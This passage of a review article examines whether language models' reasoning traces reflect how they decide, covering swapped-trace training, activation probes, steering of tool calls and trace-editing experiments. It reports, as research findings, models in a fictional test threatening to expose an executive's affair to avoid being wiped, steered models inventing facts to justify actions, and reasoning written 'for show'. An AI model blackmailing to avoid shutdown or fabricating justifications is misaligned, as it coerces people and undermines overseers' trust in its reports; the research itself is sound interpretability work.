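3. It returns again and tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. Adding them gives 10.

A conventional program wrote this trace, including the dead ends, and models learn to continue such text. Learning the format doesn't mean the network runs the program's algorithm. *ChainSearch* (2026), which also trains a model on traces from a search program, states that it does not assume this.

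Writing out the search isn't always the best use of tokens, either. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared small models that wrote searches with backtracking with models that wrote only direct solutions. On ordinary Countdown, the direct models did better at every computing budget. On a version with deeper search trees, the gap narrowed, and in some cases the backtracking models did better.

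*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models with up to a billion parameters that learned to write their chess reasoning as trees of moves. During reinforcement learning, the trees became wider but hardly any deeper. The models proposed better moves, included the right move more often, and became more likely to play the best move they had considered, but they still struggled with lines longer than five moves. Training on final results alone improved how the models proposed and chose moves more than it improved long lookahead, which resembles the pattern in four-in-a-row.

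### Training on the wrong traces

Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading a trace as the steps of an argument. They suggest that it looks like one because people often use phrases such as "wait" and "aha" when they write out their working, and a model may simply reproduce them. They accept that parts of a trace may be meaningful, but argue that this could be accidental and that users shouldn't trust an answer because of it. In a study by some of the same researchers, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers.

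Their main evidence comes from mazes. The search algorithm A* finds a shortest path by repeatedly extending the most promising square. It ranks each square n by f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps still to go. A trace of A* lists the squares in the order the algorithm handles them, with both numbers, so a program can check every step.

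Valmeekam, Stechly, Kambhampati and others trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from the solutions alone, and another from correct A* traces followed by the solutions. For a third, they paired each maze with its own solution but a different maze's trace.

On new mazes of the same kind, the model without traces solved 10.0 per cent, the model with correct traces 79.9 per cent and the model with swapped traces 83.3 per cent. None of the swapped model's traces was valid for its maze. When the researchers trained models on more open, cave-like mazes, the gap was larger, with 89.1 per cent solved using swapped traces and 56.2 per cent using correct ones. Mixtures of correct and swapped traces tended to do worse than either kind alone, which suggests that these models' performance depended more on the traces being consistent than on their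 being correct.

Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the traces more valid. It raised the accuracy of the cave model trained on correct traces from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In the model trained on the first kind of maze, that share stayed at about 98 per cent.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it makes sense to a person. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes a view between this and the ordinary reading. It treats the tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, which they could do even if their English meaning doesn't explain that computation.

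### How far do the maze results reach?

The swapped traces show that a trace can help even when it isn't about the problem being solved. They don't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores the content of its own. The model trained on swapped traces could learn nothing by relying on them, because they never contained information about the maze it was solving. Since a correct trace does contain the path, researchers would have to change the trace while the model is solving a maze to find out whether it uses that information.

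Two further experiments limit the result more directly. Valmeekam's team took Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 mazes with A* traces in ordinary English. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, trained small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems, where a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training.

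| Model and test | No trace | Swapped | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze model, familiar mazes | 10.0 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | 99.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 76.6 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, cave-like mazes | 61.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 |
| Small maths model, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| Small maths model, 20 operations | 18.0 | 16.5 | 83.3 |

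Training Qwen on swapped traces gave it no advantage over training on solutions alone in any of these tests. Correct traces helped a great deal in mazes with long corridors, but training on solutions alone worked better on the cave-like mazes. These comparisons suggest that the Qwen results don't fit the earlier ones well, although Valmeekam's team describe the two as largely consistent because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained base model.

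In the maths experiment, swapped traces were worse than no traces on familiar problems and useless on longer ones, where always answering zero would score about 15 per cent. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of traces matters for generalisation. They also found that a trace can be useful without being valid. When they scrambled the tokens in roughly the first tenth of each training trace, the model did as well as with clean traces, although none of the traces it wrote passed the checks. When they scrambled 30 per cent, accuracy at 20 operations fell to 43.5 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent without a trace, so the remaining readable steps, and perhaps the scrambled numbers, still helped.

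Even for the model with clean training, correct answers came with invalid traces more often on unfamiliar problems. The share rose from 0.5 per cent at 15 operations to 31.6 per cent at 23. Some of these errors may be harmless, because the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity has the right value.

Researchers can do this kind of checking with small models because they control all the training data and know exactly what a valid trace looks like. For the same reason, small models are a poor guide to large ones. A model trained only on A* traces has never learned how words are ordinarily used, whereas a large model has already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues themselves warn against extrapolating directly to leading systems. Some evidence from larger models weighs against this caution. Kambhampati and colleagues report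 that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on incorrect traces for question answering outperformed those fine-tuned on correct ones.

### Can language models plan?

Kambhampati and others argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves. As Chen and colleagues summarise this view, producing tokens one at a time can't support the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. Those who disagree cite the success of reasoning models in programming, mathematics and games.

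Part of the disagreement is about whether planning means producing plans that work or following a search procedure. Some models can clearly produce working plans. Zhang and Liu found that DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly every Blocksworld problem without outside search, as long as there was no cost limit. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B could follow a search procedure on familiar mazes, solving every one in the test with a valid A* trace. In the cave-like mazes, however, only a third of its correct solutions had a valid trace. A model that can write out a valid search for one kind of problem may therefore not do so reliably for another.

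The four-in-a-row study tests only whether the values of imagined future positions determine the next move. They mostly didn't, but the study covered one game and only models whose full traces were available. This result doesn't show that current models can't plan. A model might use lookahead more in a task where a single early mistake guarantees failure. It might also plan in its activations without writing the plan down, which a later section discusses.

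Shallow choices may even be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to discount distant positions because they can't predict them reliably. In the earlier example, suppose the scores after the replies are right 20 per cent of the time and the immediate scores are the best guide otherwise. Weighting the scores accordingly, as the mixed rule does with γ = 0.2, makes move A worth 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.0 and move B worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so A is the better choice.

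A weight near zero is harder to justify this way, because it would mean that even the opponent's next reply gives almost no information, though that reply adds only one piece to the board. Chen and colleagues also consider that the model may be bad at carrying values back through a long text, or may have learned to react to obvious threats instead. Putting reliable scores for the deeper positions into the trace could separate these explanations. If unreliable predictions were the problem, the model's choices should then begin to follow minimax.

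## Is the action settled before the reasoning is written?

In four-in-a-row, cutting the deeper analysis out of a trace rarely changed the model's move, perhaps because the model had chosen the move before it wrote the analysis. In 2026, several groups looked for such early choices by trying to predict an action or an answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the trace.

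A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model has decided. After reading the question about Friday's flight, the mail agent might lean towards search_mail and still call read_calendar. That initial leaning would count as a decision if it influenced the action and the reasoning seldom overturned it.

### Predicting a tool call before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a model calls a tool at all, mainly using two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They took prompts from two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the available tools can't help. From BFCL, they used simple requests that a listed tool can meet and requests that no listed tool can meet.

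They trained a linear probe on the activations just before the trace to predict whether the model would go on to call a tool. They evaluated the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case with a call higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three cases with a call score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two without one score 0.6 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a case with a call and a case without one. The probe ranks five of those pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

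The best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four settings. Predictability dropped at about 5 per cent of the way into the trace, then climbed back to almost 1 by the end. Predictions made before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80 per cent of cases.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. The dip may also reflect a limit of linear probes, which performed poorly along the reasoning trace in Boppana and colleagues' work.

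### Pushing the model towards a call

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over cases where the model later called a tool (μ₊) and over cases where it didn't (μ₋), and used the difference as the steering vector:

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Adding a multiple of v pushes the model towards a call, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The table shows the percentage of actions that the strongest push reversed. Each percentage is based on 100 new cases.

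| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered the model with a direction that separates true from false statements in a logic task, where the activations were of similar size. This reversed no actions, so disturbing the network in just any direction doesn't produce the effect.

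In one example, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool is set_volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that it can't play songs and tells the user so. With steering, it still recognizes that the tool doesn't fit the request, but concludes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and calls the tool.

Two other language models compared the steered traces with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 58 traces in which steering had induced a call from Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. When steering suppressed a call, the model more often hedged and repeated itself. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it didn't search, giving as its reason that the user hadn't named the state.

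These traces show that a model can write a justification for an action imposed on it by steering, even when the prompt gives reasons against that action. They don't show how often a model justifies an already settled action when it isn't being steered.

### What else could the probe be picking up?

The text of some prompts is enough to predict the action, for instance when no listed tool fits the request. If such clues identified 80 per cent of the no-call cases perfectly and were missing from the rest, a text-only classifier would have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 without access to the model. The no-call cases from BFCL are all mismatches of this kind, and Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only classifier for comparison. The model may well decide at once in such cases because they are obvious, but the probe's high score is weak evidence that it does.

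*Why2Speak* compares a probe with a text-only classifier on a task in which a model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason, the probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the classifier's 0.631. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model to choose without reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a probe predicted that version's choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. Probes can therefore detect an early decision, but they found little sign of one in the model that reasoned.

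In *Before the Choice* (2026), the text was a better guide than the activations to the option the model did not choose. A probe of the activations had an accuracy of 0.020 on 293 test pairs, while a baseline that used the text and the observed choice reached 0.195.

The same problem arises when an agent acts over several turns. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a question-answering agent ten times on each question and compared its activations at the fourth step across runs. With Llama-3.1-70B, questions with more similar activations across runs had less variation in the number of steps (a correlation of −0.35). But runs that had retrieved similar text also had similar activations, and the correlation disappeared after controlling for the retrieved text. Runs could also converge on a wrong answer.

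Activations can also contain information that the model doesn't act on. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. Their probes achieved AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the models often called tools they didn't need, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. A probe that detects the need for a tool may therefore not be detecting the decision to call one.

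A probe applied within the trace may detect the next word instead of the final choice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined points where a model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate about to appear and one to predict the final answer. On an artificial reasoning task with Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time and the second 22.1 per cent, close to the 18.6 per cent expected from guessing.

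In an experiment they describe as exploratory, the researchers then replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model named the other candidate in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer almost never changed. This suggests that activations can control which option a model discusses next without controlling which one it chooses.

The pattern reversed on multiple-choice knowledge questions. With Qwen3-8B and a probe that could use the whole preceding text, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option the model would mention. The probe could decode the final answer even before the trace mentioned any option by letter. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one only 11.5 per cent, so the probe wasn't simply solving the questions itself. Since Han and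 colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, they can't say which change reversed the result.

This objection applies less to a probe at the end of the prompt, when the tool call is still hundreds of tokens away, than to the near-perfect predictions at the end of the trace, when the model has often just written its conclusion.

### Where does the push take effect?

Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated their steering vector from activations before the reasoning trace, but they added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. The steering could therefore have changed an early leaning, the wording of the reasoning or the final choice of whether to call a tool, and the flip rates don't show which.

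The strongest push induced calls in 62 per cent of When2Call cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, and in 29 per cent when it had to act without a trace. If the model had fixed its choice before writing the trace, we might expect the two rates to be similar. The higher rate with reasoning would make sense if the push also worked through the tokens of the trace, although the two modes may differ in other ways.

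A more precise intervention is possible when the model doesn't reason. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, so that its first token showed whether it was calling a tool. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect.

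Adding the average difference between the two kinds of request at one layer, only at the last prompt position, made the model call a tool in every held-out "discuss" case. Subtracting it stopped every call in the "write" cases. In long customer-service episodes with many tools, the same vector induced calls in 70.0 per cent of turns that would otherwise have been text and suppressed 36.7 per cent of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5 per cent.

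These activations clearly control the action, but the model had to choose on the next token. With reasoning turned on, the model could write hundreds of tokens before choosing. To show that a choice made at the end of the prompt persists through that reasoning, a researcher would have to change the activations once, at that point, and then let the model reason without further intervention.

### Recall questions and hard science questions

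Boppana and colleagues tracked the model's answer through the whole trace in three ways. They trained a probe that pools activations across tokens, they forced the model to answer early, and they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and predict the final answer. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to abstain if the text did not clearly favor an answer.

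Boppana and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps. On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the reader matched their accuracy only later. The researchers call reasoning performative if the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing that it is already confident of its answer.

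The measure is the difference between how fast the reader's accuracy rose over the trace and how fast the other method's did. A difference near zero means the two improved at about the same rate, while a large difference means the reader was catching up with a method that had been accurate early on.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
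| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, R1's answer became easier to decode at about the same rate as it became visible in the text. The probe remained somewhat more accurate than the reader, so the figure of 0.012 doesn't mean that the two were equally accurate. GPT-OSS-120B still showed a considerable difference on hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

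Part of the early gap comes from the reader's instructions, which required it to abstain in cases where the other two methods always gave an answer. But the probe might also have been solving easy questions itself. Forced answering addresses that possibility, because R1 usually gave the same answer when it had to stop near the beginning as it did after the full trace.

The model's size also mattered. On the recall questions, the probe could decode the full R1's answer early in the trace. For the smallest version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need to work out answers that a large one can recall.

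### Do changes of mind in the text reflect changes inside?

A model that already has its answer might still write "wait" and reconsider for show. Boppana and colleagues looked for backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's traces on recall questions. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. Those traces had fewer such passages than the others (0.020 per step against 0.045). GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar difference (0.053 against 0.096).

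In the counts, these passages are about twice as common when the model is less confident, and some backtracking appears in traces where the probe detects no doubt. This evidence is too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts.

The order of the internal and written changes is even less clear. With R1 on recall questions, written reconsiderations were about twice as common shortly after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This didn't hold on the science questions, and in GPT-OSS-120B the written change tended to come before the internal one. The results also depended on the window length and the size of shift that the researchers counted.

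In some traces the answer appears settled early, while in others it changes during the reasoning. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90 per cent for one answer. When it was asked about the output of a line of Python 3 code, it first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. The model then considered the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. A confident prediction partway through a trace may therefore still change.

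### Which answers form before the reasoning?

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, none trained specifically for long reasoning, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The researchers predicted each final answer from the model's activations just before the reasoning trace. In a separate test, they replaced the trace with dots or with a similar trace that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

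| Question | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots (%) | Answers changed by a misleading trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Does a statement follow from an ordering? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

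Early answers were easiest to predict on questions where written reasoning helped least. An iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima is an obvious anachronism, but the order of several objects usually has to be worked out. Even so, dots also changed few answers on the ordering questions. The dots test used only questions that the model had answered correctly. Its prompts also still contained worked examples with reasoning, which may have made it easier to answer immediately.

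On anachronisms, where answers were the most predictable, a misleading reasoning trace still changed more than half of each model's answers. The paper describes such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still change them.

Steering the models towards the wrong answer often worked. The models then either invented a premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player, or stated correct premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers argue that the second pattern shows an answer that didn't come from the written reasoning. But they too added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the answer directly.

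The results were weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than steering in a random direction. But Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the same model's tool calls were highly predictable before it wrote its reasoning. Whether a choice can be predicted before the reasoning can therefore depend on the task, even within one model.

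Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three reasoning models to answer after each sentence of their traces. To focus on problems where reasoning makes a difference, they excluded cases where the model was already right without a trace or gained little confidence from it. Confidence in the final answer typically jumped after a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. This came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in Gemma-4-26B and 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the dataset. Before the boundary, the models often gave other answers with high confidence.

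Scalena and colleagues tested the text on either side of the boundary by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs. When they made the same change only after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95 per cent. Changing half the numbers lowered these figures to 27 and 72 per cent.

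They conclude that the later text has little or no influence, but changing half its numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, so it evidently has some. The comparison is also biased towards their conclusion, because when they altered the later part, the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) likewise stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of school maths problems and found that the models worked towards the answer step by step instead of starting with it.

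### When does a leaning amount to a decision?

The evidence that a model settles its answer before writing its reasoning is clearest for questions it can answer from memory or by recognising something familiar. The answer can be predicted before the reasoning begins, the model gives the same answer when forced to stop early, and its own reasoning seldom changes it. Even then, misleading text can reverse the decision.

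Such a decision can also be wrong, and reasoning doesn't reliably correct it. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. With reasoning, it still recommended walking in 85 to 100 per cent of sampled runs, depending on the instructions. Reasoning had seemed to help in earlier runs, but a lower token limit had cut off many of those traces before they reached an answer.

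Jo also used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in a recommendation to walk, and in 5 of 6 that ended in a recommendation to drive. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model making the recommendation can start out leaning strongly toward one option and still recommend the other.

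A model's early leaning usually doesn't settle its final choice in multi-step maths, hard science questions or deciding when to speak in a conversation, because the choice is hard to predict before the reasoning trace begins or the answer changes along the way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents in grid worlds also typically settle on a move during the trace, about halfway through, after changing their preference six times on average.

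Models probably settle some tool calls before writing any reasoning and others while writing it. If a user asks for a song and the only tool is set_volume, a model may need no reasoning to rule it out. The choice between search_mail and read_calendar is less obvious when the task is to check whether a flight has been rescheduled, and the published flip rates don't show whether a model settles that kind of choice before it starts to write.

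## Does changing the written reasoning change the action?

Many experiments that change a model's written reasoning build on tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning on these questions averaged only four sentences.

One question described a population in which 30 per cent of people own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures to get the right answer, 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

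For four of the question sets, the table gives the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12 | 23 | −4.7 |
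| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 0.8 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the reasoning affected many answers but barely improved accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording.

On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the large model's. In a separate test on addition, reasoning changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the problem easier. This fits the evidence that a model's answer to an easy question is often determined before it writes anything.

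An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. After the researchers inserted a mistake, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning, so it could have corrected the mistake and reached its original answer while still using the written reasoning.

### Sentences the model would not have written

An edited trace may contain text that the model would never have produced. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. They compared the two kinds of edit in a fictional scenario. A model working as a company's e-mail assistant reads that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that this executive is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair.

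The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and other second thoughts into the traces. They wrote the off-policy sentences themselves or took them from different traces. To get each on-policy sentence, they sampled many continuations from the model at the chosen point and picked one with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while some kinds of on-policy sentence reduced it by up to 100 per cent.

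In one trace, the model kept discussing the executive's keycard after the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this." In another, the model itself generated "However, that's speculative" about a plan to interfere with the wipe, then switched to writing to the board.

In the text right after the insertion, the models changed their plans after 65 per cent of handwritten sentences and 67 per cent of sampled ones. The difference in final actions therefore probably arose later, perhaps because the models gradually returned to their earlier plans.

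Sampled sentences also tend to refer to the plan under discussion, so they differ from handwritten ones in content as well as likelihood. Sentences that the researchers constructed with the help of the model's token probabilities still worked less well than sampled ones. In mathematics, however, only 9 per cent of handwritten edits had no immediate effect, compared with 32 per cent of sampled sentences.

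There is little sign that models resist edits because they recognise tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four open reasoning models that someone might have altered their traces. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling whether a trace had been altered, often even when its second half was missing. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. A model might still react to an odd sentence without being able to report that it was odd.

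Redundancy is another reason small edits often fail. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step seldom matters, because the model can recover the answer from other steps. In the grid worlds of *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, an inserted sentence also shifted the agent's move less the later it appeared in the trace.

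### Reasoning at the moment of action

An agent acts repeatedly while its surroundings change, whereas answering an exam question takes one decision. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied an agent that has to track such changes in a small file system with three log files and a report. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked.

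The first observation lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, the system reports that a background job has switched the lock on one file, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can work this out from the history, which always stays in the prompt, or use a turn to check the file.

The researchers switched the model's reasoning on or off and varied how much of its earlier output stayed in the prompt. They counted every attempt to move or delete a file still in the log folder and calculated the percentage that targeted locked files.

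| New reasoning | Earlier output kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Yes | Commands and short replies | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Yes | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Reasoning before each action lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, even when the program deleted that reasoning before the next turn. When the program kept the old reasoning, the rate fell by only another 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The pattern was similar for Qwen3.5-9B, though less certain. Both models also archived more files when they reasoned, so they weren't avoiding violations by doing less.

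Keeping an agent's earlier reasoning in the prompt helped more when the agent wrote no new reasoning before acting. When Qwen3-8B acted this way in 400 saved situations, it broke a lock in 5.25 per cent of them if the prompt included only its earlier commands, and in 1.25 per cent if the prompt also included its earlier replies and reasoning. The short replies accounted for most of this improvement. In episodes of sixteen turns instead of eight, keeping the full reasoning helped even when the agent reasoned at every step, and cut the share of attempts on locked files from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

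### A stored note that goes out of date

Old reasoning describes the locks as they were when the agent wrote it. An invented episode that follows the task's rules shows how this can cause an error.

1. The first observation lists beta.log as locked.
2. The agent opens the log folder and lists the files. The system then announces that a job has switched the lock on beta.log.
3. The agent correctly writes "beta.log is unlocked". It uses its next two commands to check gamma.log and the report.
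4. The system announces another switch of beta.log. The file is locked again, so the agent's note is now wrong.
5. The agent chooses its next command. If it relies on the note, it tries to move beta.log and breaks the rule. If it works through the history (locked, unlocked, locked), it leaves the file alone.

For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 situations from saved episodes in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They had the model choose its next command with and without another announcement that the lock had switched. The table shows in how many situations the model tried to move the file.

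| Model | New reasoning | No further switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 | 1 |

Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly responded to the announcement. Removing its notes reduced its attempts to move the newly locked file from 31 to 10, so the notes had made this error more common. New reasoning made both models respond more, and Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file first.

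Qwen3-8B still made 21 errors when it reasoned. In all of them, the lock on the same file had switched earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded in its trace that the file was unlocked. In 11 traces, it wrote that the lock had switched "again". The researchers then numbered the announcements and explained that each was a separate event, which halved the errors from 26 to 13 in a fresh run. The model therefore seems to have made the mistake in its reasoning and then acted on it.

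### Giving the agent different reasoning

To find out what made the reasoning useful, Mouseli and Moayedi kept 400 histories fixed and varied the text just before the command. The percentages below are again the share of attempts aimed at locked files, but they aren't directly comparable with those for full episodes.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 40 |
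| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 47 | 40 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82 | 40 |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

The dots made no clear difference, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. The 82 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 28 attempts.

The accurate table listed every lock, yet the models still often moved locked files. The table also made Qwen3-8B act more and check less, so total violations rose from 21 to 32, although the rate per attempt fell. The models apparently needed the reasoning both to work out which files were locked and to choose a permitted command based on that information.

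In another test, the researchers built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. Qwen3-8B reasoned about each version separately, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning traces. With its own reasoning, the model never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the trace for the unlocked version, it tried to move the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45). In those 43 cases, the agent acted on the reasoning even though the history in the prompt still showed that the file was locked.

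Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in these pairs. When the lock had switched once since the start of the episode, the result also held for Qwen3-8B, but swapping the traces made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B.

Some sentences in the reasoning affect the action more than others. When the researchers reversed only the direct statements about the lock in the model's own trace, the agent's choice to move the file or leave it changed in just one pair. One edited trace by Qwen3.5-9B listed alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the instruction "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. The action seems to follow the plan or conclusion. Similarly, in four-in-a-row, cutting only the deeper analysis rarely changed a model's move.

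These edits all change a finished trace. A statement about a lock may have shaped the plan while the model was writing it, even if reversing the statement afterwards has no effect. To test for that, a researcher has to change a sentence and have the model rewrite everything after it.

### Regenerating the trace from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this by resampling. For a sentence S, the method works as follows.

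1. Keep the trace up to the point just before S, and have the model write the rest 100 times.
2. Do the same with S included.
3. From the first set, keep only the runs in which the sentence that replaced S has a different meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

importance(S) = KL(p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S)).

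Suppose the mail agent calls search_mail in 90 per cent of runs after writing "The calendar may only have the date", and in 60 per cent of runs where it writes something else there. The sentence's importance is then about 0.31. If the second figure were 88 per cent, the importance would be about 0.002.

The researchers applied the method to ten hard mathematics problems, using a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters. Its traces averaged 144 sentences. Under resampling, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back and reconsider. Under forced answering, they had been calculations. A calculation changes the answer the model can give at that moment, but once the model has a plan, it may do the calculation anyway when the sentence is resampled.

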